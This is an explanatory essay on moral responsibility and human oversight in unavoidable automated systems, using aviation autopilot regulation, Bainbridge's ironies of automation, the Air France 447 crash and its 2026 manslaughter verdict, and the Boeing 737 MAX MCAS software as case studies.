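# Human judgement and moral responsibility in automated systems people cannot opt out of

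## What makes an automated decision unavoidable, and where human judgement goes

Automated systems make or shape many decisions that can deprive people of their lives, income or liberty. Autopilots hold airliners at their assigned altitudes, driving software steers taxis through city traffic, and government computers work out who owes money to the state. Engineers and psychologists have long asked what people can still usefully decide once a machine does most of the work, while philosophers and lawyers have asked who should be held responsible for the harm when such a system fails. Both questions are hardest when the people affected cannot opt out.

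Aviation has faced this problem the longest. *Flying High for AI?* (Emanuilov and Dheu, 2021) traces aviation's automation to Lawrence Sperry's autopilot of 1912 and describes automatic landing as a standard feature of commercial aviation today.

A morally consequential decision is a choice that can seriously harm or wrong someone, whether or not anyone sees it as a moral choice. A captain who diverts to the nearest airport for a passenger with chest pains knows that the passenger's life may depend on the choice. An engineer who sets the threshold for a cockpit warning may think of the job as calibration, but the threshold can affect the people on board just as seriously.

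An automated system is unavoidable when its operators, or the people it affects, cannot refuse it without giving up something they need. The operator is the person nearest the system who supervises it or can intervene, such as a pilot, the safety driver of a test car or a caseworker in a benefits office. People can refuse almost any system in some way, but how much they lose by refusing varies widely, and so does the reason they lose it.

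### Four sources of unavoidability

A legal mandate is the clearest reason people cannot avoid an automated decision. A statute or regulation requires certain equipment, and anyone who goes without it loses access to a place or an activity.

Technical necessity arises when people are too slow or too imprecise for the task. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), gives the example of a pressurised water reactor, where a fault can develop within seconds and only an automatic response is fast enough. Bainbridge argued that if engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Modern aircraft show a milder form of this necessity. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a pilot's controls in a "fly-by-wire" aircraft send signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces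 through hydraulic or electric actuators. The crew can disconnect the autopilot, but their inputs ordinarily still pass through the computer.

An employer's rule can make an automated system unavoidable for staff even when no law or physical constraint does. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The operators were able to turn the automation off and wanted to, but supervision prevented them.

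Finally, people may have no practical alternative even when nobody has ordered them to accept an automated decision. Airline passengers cannot choose a crew that will fly by hand, so they can avoid automation only by not flying. Someone who lives on a state benefit cannot claim it from a different government.

These sources often overlap, and they affect operators, the people a system serves, and bystanders differently. Operators can usually refuse to take part if they are willing to lose their jobs, and only they have a switch within reach. The people served, such as passengers or benefit claimants, get something in return for the risk but seldom have a say in the design. Bystanders, such as a household under a flight path or a pedestrian who steps out in front of a driverless car, get nothing in return and may not know that the system exists. A safeguard for one group can therefore do little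 for another. An autopilot's disconnect button, for example, gives the pilot a choice, but the passengers depend on the pilot to use it well.

### What an airliner's autopilot does, and when it is compulsory

An autopilot flies an aircraft along a path, or at a height and speed, that the crew has selected. The crew still decides whether to depart, which height to request, how far to steer around a storm, when to divert, and whether to believe the instruments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states in *Flightpath Management* (2022), its guidance for airlines, that the pilot flying is "always controlling the airplane whether autoflight systems are on or off". This wording assigns the pilot a duty more than it describes the pilot's physical actions.

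The clearest legal mandate applies between roughly 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where airliners commonly cruise. Controllers there keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically, an arrangement called "reduced vertical separation minimum" (RVSM). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix G to Part 91*, an aircraft in this airspace must carry two independent altitude measurement systems, an altitude alert and at least one automatic altitude control system. The control system must keep the aircraft within 65 feet of its set altitude in straight and level flight in smooth air, or within 130 feet for some older designs. The mandate covers only altitude, so it does not require automatic steering.

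Appendix G requires aircraft to carry automatic altitude control but does not require the crew to switch it on. That requirement appears in FAA guidance, *Authorization of Aircraft and Operators for Flight in Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum* (2019), under which the system "must be operative and engaged during level cruise", except when the crew need to disengage it for reasons such as turbulence or retrimming the aircraft. The legal force of that "must" is uncertain, because the FAA reserves the word for requirements that come from regulation or that a system needs to work properly, and the appendix has no regulation on engagement. In practice this makes little difference, because the same guidance asks airlines to include the procedure in crew training, and an airline that applies for an individual RVSM authorisation must submit its procedures to the regulator.

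British rules also treat equipment and engagement separately. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA) *SPA.RVSM.110 RVSM equipment requirements* makes the equipment compulsory. The CAA's *AMC2 SPA.RVSM.105 RVSM operational approval* uses the weaker "should" for engaging the system in level cruise, with the same exceptions.

Crews and airlines can sometimes fly without the equipment. If automatic altitude control fails before the aircraft reaches this airspace, the pilot should ask for a route that avoids it. If it fails inside, the crew tells the controller, who doubles the vertical gap from other aircraft to 2,000 feet and normally clears the aircraft out of the band. The FAA may also excuse a single flight if controllers can fit it in safely. An airline that never wanted to use the equipment could fly lower, where jets burn more fuel. The system is therefore unavoidable in the sense defined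 above, because refusing it is lawful but expensive.

Beyond the legal minimum, each airline sets its own policy on when pilots use the autopilot. In non-binding guidance from 2022, the FAA warns airlines against requiring automation too much, because pilots who never fly by hand lose the skill. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals manually, and potentially an entire flight, when the captain judges it sensible. Given the RVSM guidance, flying an entire flight by hand suits only flights that cruise outside the band. The FAA also accepts that some conditions and airspace procedures call for the autopilot's precision. An airline may still set a stricter policy, in which case a pilot who would rather fly by hand is restricted by an employer's rule rather than a law.

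Even when fog makes visibility very low, automatic landing is not compulsory for every airline. Regulators sort low-visibility approaches into categories, with Categories II and III for the worst conditions. Under the FAA's *AC 120-118* (2018), airlines may fly these approaches only as their individual operating authorisations allow. The guidance provides for both automatic landing, in which the autopilot lands the aircraft, and head-up guidance, in which the pilot lands by hand while following symbols on a transparent display. But a crew whose aircraft and authorisation cover only automatic landing must either use the autopilot or divert to another airport.

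### Levels of automation

The autopilot example shows that "automated" is too coarse a word. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed more exact terms in 2000. As Elish summarises their work, automation is a device or system that partly or fully carries out a function that a human operator once performed or could perform. They set out ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. In between, the computer may suggest options, act once a person approves, or act unless a person objects in time.

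The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) classifies each task separately, in four categories, instead of giving the whole aircraft a single score, because the same aircraft can hold its altitude automatically while the crew alone chooses the destination.

| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
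| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No |

An autopilot that holds altitude in cruise belongs in the supervised category because the pilot could do the job and must watch the machine do it. In the autonomous category, the pilot has no way to perform the task, so they cannot refuse the automation and have no duty to supervise it.

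### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's 1983 paper is the classic argument that supervised automation, which combines a reliable machine with a human check, works less well than it looks. Bainbridge observed that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. The designers' own mistakes then become a major source of trouble. They also leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate, and for which they may have provided little support.

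Watching the machine is the first of these leftover tasks. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if engineers installed the computer because it weighs more factors, faster and more accurately than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable, and may have no good basis for that judgement.

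The other task left to the operator is taking over when something goes wrong. Manual skill fades without use, especially the fine sense of how much to correct and when. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. It also takes time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge described manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over in seconds can't do this, and the situation is probably abnormal and needs more skill than usual. The Air France crash of 2009 made this problem famous among pilots. The problem also leads to Bainbridge's "final irony", that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

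Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, mostly from process plants, and does not measure how often these failures occur. Later evidence from aviation supports its central claim about skill. The FAA reported in 2022 that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of their flight time, usually during take-off and landing, and that analyses of accidents and incidents had identified fading manual skills as a potential weakness.

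The Pan American regional aviation safety group (RASG-PA) considers it undeniable, in *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), that new cockpit technology has reduced the rate of fatal accidents, citing Airbus statistics for 1958 to 2022. Airbus, as a manufacturer, has an interest in that conclusion, but the FAA also credits automation, in its 2025 framework, with reducing mid-air collisions, loss of control and flights into terrain. Bainbridge's argument is compatible with these gains, because it concerns the accidents that remain and the position of the person at the controls when one begins.

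### Where the judgement goes

If the operator is left with monitoring and rare emergencies, other people must already have made most of the decisions. The RVSM rules are an example. For aircraft that broadcast their position to controllers, Appendix G allows up to 200 feet of error in the altimetry system, and normally another 65 feet in the automatic altitude control. If two aircraft passed at adjacent levels, the upper one 265 feet too low and the lower one 265 feet too high, they would be 470 feet apart instead of 1,000. Regulators had to judge how much of that separation could safely be lost to equipment error. They could make this morally consequential decision about everyone on board better than any pilot in the air, because they had time to consult engineers and study data.

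Designers exercise the same kind of judgement. Under the FAA's 2025 framework, the designer must decide the pilot's role and ensure that a qualified pilot can fill it. According to the framework, designers struggle to anticipate the variety of aircraft, pilots and conditions in real operations, and the pilot must manage whatever the designers missed with the capabilities available.

Managers also share responsibility, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows. Operators there shut off emergency pumps that the safety system had started automatically, and part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that, without human failures, the event would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse but also points to the plant's design and management. The control room had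 no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also chosen to keep the reactor running even though a clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks.

Early judgement is calmer and easier to review, but it is made far from the cases it decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) points out that the designers of an automated decision system settle in advance how it should decide, and rarely see the effect on the individuals concerned. An operator may see that a case is unusual but lack the power to treat it differently.

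### Control, knowledge and the pilot in command

This separation matters because philosophers usually hold people morally responsible only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or could have known, that the action could lead to harm. The encyclopedia adds a third condition, that the person acted freely. A designer may have had control years earlier without knowing anything about the particular case, while an operator may know in the final seconds what is about to happen and be unable to stop it.

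Blame is harder to assign when many people contribute to a failure. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a poor interface and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

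A responsibility gap occurs when an automated system causes harm and nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for being morally responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that these gaps would grow as computers became more complex and people lost direct control over them. Other philosophers dispute that the gaps exist.

Although that dispute is unresolved, aviation law already assigns responsibility. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, section 91.3 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and gives that pilot final authority over it. In an in-flight emergency that demands immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, which includes switching off an autopilot that guidance or company policy would keep engaged. This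 authority partly justifies the pilot's responsibility, but the section assigns that responsibility by role, with no test of what the pilot knew or could control. Speciale and Venhuizen, in *The Pilot in Command and the FARs*, find that the regulations are clear about who is responsible but often silent on several other significant questions. Under the FAA's 2025 framework, manufacturers must design systems that perform their intended function, and airlines must support the pilot. The pilot must operate safely with the systems the aircraft has, in whatever conditions the flight meets.

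## Air France 447: the autopilot hands control back to the pilots

Air France flight 447 took off from Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Less than four hours later, over the Atlantic, the autopilot of the Airbus A330 disconnected and left two co-pilots to fly by hand. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later, and all 228 people died. When an automated system gives control back to a human, it is called a handover, and this crash is the best-known example of one that went wrong.

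Search teams took 23 months to recover the flight recorders from the seabed. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, used them to reconstruct the flight second by second in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The report gives times in Coordinated Universal Time.

### Two separate systems dropped out together

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, all heated. At high altitude, ice crystals can enter a probe faster than the heater melts them. The measured pressure then drops, and so does the calculated speed. In the BEA's worked example, an A330 flying at 272 knots would show 97 knots, and its altimeter would read about 300 feet too low. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

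Two sets of computers on flight 447 reacted to the false speeds. The computers that run the autopilot need at least two speed sources that agree. Without them, the autopilot and the automatic control of engine thrust disconnected.

The flight control computers, which process the pilots' sidestick inputs, switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". Normal law includes flight-envelope protection, software that stops a pilot's inputs from taking the aircraft beyond safe limits. In normal law the aircraft will not stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back, but in alternate law it can. Flight-envelope protection works whether or not the autopilot is on, though Elish conflates the two systems by describing normal law as a mode in which the autopilot's decisions override the pilot's. The crew of flight 447 lost both the autopilot and this protection within seconds.

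An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes too steep and the wing loses lift. This can happen even when the engines are working normally. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. At cruising height, the A330's normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning.

Alternate law also changed how the aircraft handled. Roll control became more direct and unfamiliar, so the pilot had to work to keep the wings level. The computers still held the aircraft close to level flight if the pilot left the stick alone, but this removed a cue that the aircraft was approaching a stall. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who is slowing towards a stall has to pull harder and harder to stay level, whereas an A330 in alternate law can slow into a stall with no pull on the stick. Certification authorities had accepted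 this behaviour because flight-envelope protection made it safe, but alternate law removes that protection.

### From cruise to impact

The captain left the cockpit for a scheduled rest at around 02:02. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, who had 2,936 flight hours, was flying, and the co-pilot in the left-hand seat, who had 6,547, was monitoring. The captain had implicitly made the less experienced man his deputy, but had not said so in front of both co-pilots. At about 02:08 they turned the aircraft 12 degrees left, probably to avoid weather on the radar.

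The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05, at 35,000 feet, and the pilot flying said, "I have the controls." The aircraft rolled about eight degrees to the right in two seconds, and he moved the stick left and back. The BEA judged his nose-up inputs abrupt and excessive for that altitude. Within about five seconds, these inputs had set off a brief stall warning.

The monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds" at 02:10:16 and noted the change to alternate law. He then read out messages from the central warning display. Meanwhile the nose rose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and several times asked the pilot flying to descend. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. By 02:10:36 the left-hand speed display was working again and showed 223 knots, about 50 knots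 less than before the disconnection.

At 02:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled the nose up, which resembles the response pilots learned for low altitude. At this height the engines could not produce enough thrust to overcome the drag. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall. At 02:11:37 the monitoring pilot took over the controls, but the pilot flying took them back almost at once without saying so.

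The captain returned at about 02:11:42. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was deep in a stall, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The software was designed to treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, because the sensors need a good flow of air to measure correctly. This rule prevents false alarms, but it also switched off the warning in an extreme stall.

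From then on, the stall warning misled anyone who relied on it. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was correct, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he reacted by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

About 40 seconds before impact, the recorder captured both co-pilots moving their sidesticks at the same time. On this Airbus design, both sticks work unless one pilot takes priority, and the computers add the two inputs together, although Elish writes that only one pilot can control the aircraft at a time. The design's weakness is that neither pilot can easily tell what the other is doing. The BEA's *Dual inputs* explains that a pilot can hardly see the other's stick move and feels no force from it, so aircraft of this kind have a warning for simultaneous inputs. The recordings stopped at 02:14:28 with the nose still 16 degrees up.

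### Why the crew did not recognise the stall

None of the three pilots ever said that the aircraft was stalling. The BEA traced this partly to what the cockpit showed them. A monitoring function in the flight control computers detected the blockage of several Pitot probes, as designed, but no message on the central display identified the speed readings as the problem. The crew saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law, in a rapidly changing list.

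The display showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. The pilot flying said he had the impression of speed, and he cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may also have misread the airframe's shaking. On the A330 such shaking occurs only near a stall, but training material had linked it to excessive speed as well.

The flight director, which displays crossbars showing a pilot where to point the nose, may also have misled him. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings failed, then came back several times without any action from the crew, at one point indicating a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. A pilot who trusted them would have had reason to doubt the stall warning. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning, so the crew may not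 have taken in the stall warning when it began.

The BEA studied earlier cases in which A330s and A340s lost their speed readings in cruise, and found that no crew had applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Almost all the crews that heard a stall warning had thought it surprising and irrelevant. This is good evidence that the first reactions on flight 447 were not peculiar to its pilots. It does not explain everything, because the earlier crews had stayed close to their flight paths. The BEA could explain the first sharp pull as a startled reaction. It found it much harder to understand why the pilot kept pulling, and could only suggest possible reasons, such as mental overload or an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

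### What monitoring does to skill and attention

Long-haul pilots get little practice at the manual skills that Bainbridge expected to fade, as the crew's logbooks show. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours but only 16 landings, or one for every 23 hours.

The most direct test of the idea came from a team led by Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how prolonged use of automation affects manual flying. The team put 16 experienced pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for routine and non-routine flights. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots flew three phases of flight under three conditions: automatic flight, manual control, and manual control using only basic instrument readings. The researchers counted the tasks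 on which a pilot made at least one significant error in speed, altitude or course, and asked the pilots what they were thinking about as they flew.

The pilots' manual skills had held up better than their mental ones. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that most skills had stayed relatively intact, but some mental skills had weakened, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. NASA slides on the same study distinguish hand-eye skills, which last once a pilot has learned them well, from the recall of procedures and steps of reasoning, which needs regular practice. *Prolonged Use of Automation Dulls Pilots' Edge* (AIN, 2014) reports that the problems occurred among pilots who relied on the computers and let their thoughts drift. This is a correlation among 16 people, so it cannot settle whether drifting thoughts weaken skills or less able pilots drift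 more. Elish cites a separate 2014 study by Casner and Jonathan Schooler for the more general finding that pilots' awareness falls as automation increases.

These results fit one part of the accident well. Both co-pilots noticed that they had lost their speed readings, and neither called for the procedure for this, which is a failure of recall. They had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months, but without the many warnings they met over the Atlantic.

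Skill loss is a weaker explanation for the rough handling. Casner and colleagues would predict that a trained pilot can still fly by hand, but neither co-pilot had ever practised doing so at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies, so they had no such skill to lose. Their only simulator training on stalls was years earlier, on the smaller A320, at about 10,000 feet, and they expected the warning and had prepared their response. There is also little sign that they had stopped paying attention. In the minutes before the autopilot disconnected, they discussed the temperature and the turbulence and warned the cabin crew of bumps ahead.

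### The moral crumple zone

Elish used the accident to explain how blame falls on the person nearest the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish notes that this can happen whether or not anyone intends it.

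The argument depends on how regulators certify an autopilot. They approve it as equipment that works under stated conditions and gives the pilot a specified time to take over when those conditions end. On flight 447 the autopilot lost valid speed readings and disconnected, as it should, so by the standard of its certification it had not failed. The problem was in the interaction between the automation and the crew. Because no certificate covers that interaction, the pilots were the only part of the system left to call faulty.

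The FAA circular that Elish cites for this rule applies to small aeroplanes, not airliners. But the BEA found a similar gap in the approval of the A330. Certification assumes a crew of ordinary skill with suitable training, yet no method existed for checking whether a training programme was suitable. The A330's evaluators had not asked for any training specific to the loss of airspeed readings.

Elish also points to a contradiction in how people talk about automation. In 1986 a newspaper reported that the new A320's computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". If the computers are safer than the pilot in normal flight, it is odd that airlines and regulators treat the pilot as safer in an emergency, when the pilot has only seconds to take over. The law makes the pilot in command responsible throughout the flight.

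One objection is that the pilots of flight 447 did have control. The BEA found that the control surfaces followed their inputs throughout, and that those inputs took the aircraft outside its safe limits. But the pilots did not understand what was happening. Elish replies that they had enough information to act, but that the system had left them badly placed to use it. On this account, the pilots lacked knowledge more than control, which leaves room for the view that they deserved some of the blame, though much less than they got.

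### Therac-25, where the blame went elsewhere

Elish cites the Therac-25 radiation machine as an example of an automated system without a moral crumple zone. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not. The technician would then deliver another dose. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline, and patients sued the manufacturer.

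Elish draws three conditions from the comparison. The first is timing: crumple zones tend to form straight after a highly publicised accident, while news coverage is shaping opinion and few facts are known. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when months of inquiry had already found fault with the manufacturer. The second condition is that the operators know something is wrong and seem able to fix it. This was true of the pilots of flight 447, but the Therac-25 technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients who felt pain. The third is that the automation behaves as its designers intended, which makes it easier to call the machine sound and the people faulty. This was the case at Three Mile Island and on flight 447, but not with the Therac-25.

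Three cases are too few to establish general conditions, and flight 447 fits the first condition badly. The blame moved onto the crew because of more evidence, not a shortage of it. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), attention after the crash centred on the frozen speed sensors. Investigators had no recording of the pilots' actions until May 2011. The headlines about pilot error that Elish quotes date from 2012 and drew on the official report.

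### From the crash report to the appeal court

The BEA does not apportion blame, and the body of its report discusses training, cockpit design and weak oversight of the airline at length. But its summary lists six events that led to the accident, and five of them are things the crew did or failed to do. The other is the inconsistent speed readings. Elish found that American news outlets built their stories on the crew's confusion. A CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known of the icing problem and had begun to replace the probes.

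The courts took far longer to decide whether Airbus and Air France were criminally liable. Investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, but in May 2021 the Paris appeal court overturned that decision and sent both companies to trial for involuntary manslaughter. Prosecutors then asked the trial court to drop the charges, and on 17 April 2023 it acquitted both companies. According to Claims Journal, the court accepted that they had been imprudent but found "no indisputable link of causality" between their errors and the deaths.

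The prosecutors appealed anyway, and at the second trial in autumn 2025 they asked for convictions. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court found both companies guilty. It fined each €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), the maximum for the offence. They were "solely and entirely responsible", in the words quoted in Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026).

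The court published its reasons in outline as *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), a list of the faults it had found. It held four against Airbus:

- Airbus had not added a cockpit message explaining the cause of the failure, although it could have done so after the first incidents involving all three probes.
- It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident. The court relied on experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
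- It had kept the failure in the category "major" when it should have been "hazardous". The higher category would have allowed the European regulator to order corrective action and the grounding of the aircraft.
- It had been slow to pass on what it knew to the airlines.

Air France was at fault because its training was missing or unsuitable for the situation the crew met, and because it gave too little weight to its own pilots' reports of repeated probe icing in 2008 and 2009.

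The appeal court held that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and rejected the defence that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the accident. The trial court had already found carelessness, so the two courts disagreed mainly about causation. To convict, a judge must be sure what three startled pilots would have done with a clearer message or better training.

The appeal court's conclusion is reasonable, but the BEA's evidence makes "certain" a strong word for it. Several other crews had missed the same procedure, and the display did not show a diagnosis that the computers had in effect already made, so a plain message would probably have helped. But those other crews kept control of their aircraft with the same displays. Since the BEA could not say why the pilot flying kept pulling back, it is hard to be certain that a message would have stopped him.

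Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) says the company wants a review of the legal questions and points out that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that a third full trial was possible if the court faulted the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026). No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

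### How far the verdict answers Elish

The ruling appears to contradict the idea of a moral crumple zone, since the court shifted the blame from the pilots to the manufacturer and the airline. The president of the victims' association said it had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots. The SNPL (2026), the French airline pilots' union, which had joined the case as a civil party because it objected to blaming the pilots alone, read the judgment the same way.

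Elish's claim, however, concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and does not address legal liability. A conviction in Paris 17 years after the crash does not refute a claim about newspaper coverage in 2012. The events leading to the conviction also give the claim some support. Judges or prosecutors sided with the companies in 2019 and again in 2023, and the pilots were not alive to give their own account. The companies lost little money, as Reuters put the fines at a few minutes of either company's revenue.

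The ruling does weaken Elish's argument that when equipment performs as certified, only the human can have malfunctioned. Despite the certification, the appeal court treated Airbus's own classification of the failure as negligent. The BEA had already questioned the missing message, the returning crossbars and the stall warning's cut-out in 2012, so certification did not hide these problems from specialists. It protected Airbus less in law than Elish's account implies, although it may still have shaped what the public believed.

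A verdict of sole responsibility can also misplace blame. Before the crash, the European regulator had analysed the icing incidents and confirmed that the failure was serious, but decided not to make replacing the probes compulsory. The regulator was not on trial, and the appeal court attributed the lack of a mandatory order to Airbus, for having rated the failure's severity too low.

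## Boeing 737 MAX: software the pilots had not been told about

Software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, whereas on flight 447 the automation had disconnected and left the pilots to fly. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), and Boeing had not told the Lion Air pilots that it existed.

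### What MCAS did and why Boeing added it

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. When the nose is already high, the engine housings produce extra lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, so the pilot needs less force on the control column to raise the nose further. Certification rules require the column to become harder to pull as an aircraft nears a stall. Boeing added the MCAS software to make the MAX handle like its predecessors in this situation (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

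MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or "trim", its angle so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. They normally use thumb switches that run an electric motor, but they can also turn a wheel by hand. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying manually, with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack was too high, it moved the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees towards nose-down in a little over nine seconds. Boeing's original limit was 0.6 degrees, but engineers raised it in 2016, after flight tests, so that MCAS would also work at low speed.

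The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the thumb switches, but if the reading was still high, it started again five seconds after the pilot let go. Pulling back on the column, which stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. A single faulty sensor could therefore cause repeated nose-down movements for as long as the fault lasted.

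### The pilot as part of the safety case

Aircraft engineers rate each failure by its severity, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. A "major" failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a "catastrophic" one may happen no more than about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction in normal flight as major. The Paris appeal court later faulted Airbus for giving the same rating to the loss of airspeed readings.

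That rating depended on how the pilots responded. Boeing assumed that a crew would notice the unwanted movement and begin to correct it within about four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved only about one degree. The crew would then trim the aircraft back to normal and, if the movement continued, cut power to the motor. Boeing also treated repeated activations as no worse than a single one, because it expected the crew to undo each one fully before the next.

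The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined these assumptions in September 2019. It found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it, so the test pilots got none of the other warnings such a failure produces. Boeing also had some evidence against its assumption. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the MAX, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted stabiliser movement in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. One session with an early version of the system proves little about crews in general, but it was a good reason to run more tests.

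Boeing was not solely at fault. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the company's assumptions about pilots were wrong but matched official certification guidance.

### Why the manuals left it out

Boeing reasoned that pilots already knew how to deal with a runaway stabiliser and did not need to know what had caused it. It also had a commercial reason to keep the differences from older 737s small. Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to move to the MAX after a short computer course, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required simulator training.

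In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to approve leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who decided on training agreed, but they knew only about the earlier, weaker version of the system. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled those officials about the change to MCAS.

The safety case relied on the pilots' judgement, but the manual left out information they needed to exercise it. The crew had a duty but lacked the knowledge that philosophers normally consider necessary for responsibility.

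### Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, mechanics fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, from Bali to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, turned off the stabiliser motor with the cutoff switches and completed the flight by trimming manually. According to the Indonesian investigators' *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019), the crew's entry in the defect log left out the continuous stall warning and the use of the switches, and nobody repaired the fault.

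On the next morning's flight, the stall warning shook the control column from take-off, and the pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. MCAS started when the crew retracted the flaps. The captain trimmed against it more than 20 times and kept the aircraft under control for several minutes. He then handed the controls to the co-pilot without explaining what he had been doing. The co-pilot's corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 13 minutes after take-off.

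The captain had found a response that worked, but he had no name for the problem and may not have realised how much depended on his trimming. A paragraph about the software in the manual would have helped him explain the problem to the co-pilot.

Of the nine contributing factors the investigators listed, five concern the aircraft's design, its certification or the information that came with it, and three concern the sensor and the maintenance records. Only one concerns the crew of flight 610, who did not manage the alerts and repeated activations well and whose training records already showed weaknesses. The BEA's summary of flight 447, by contrast, put more emphasis on the crew than on the aircraft. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that Boeing's part came first in the chain of events, but that the accident would not have happened without the other factors.

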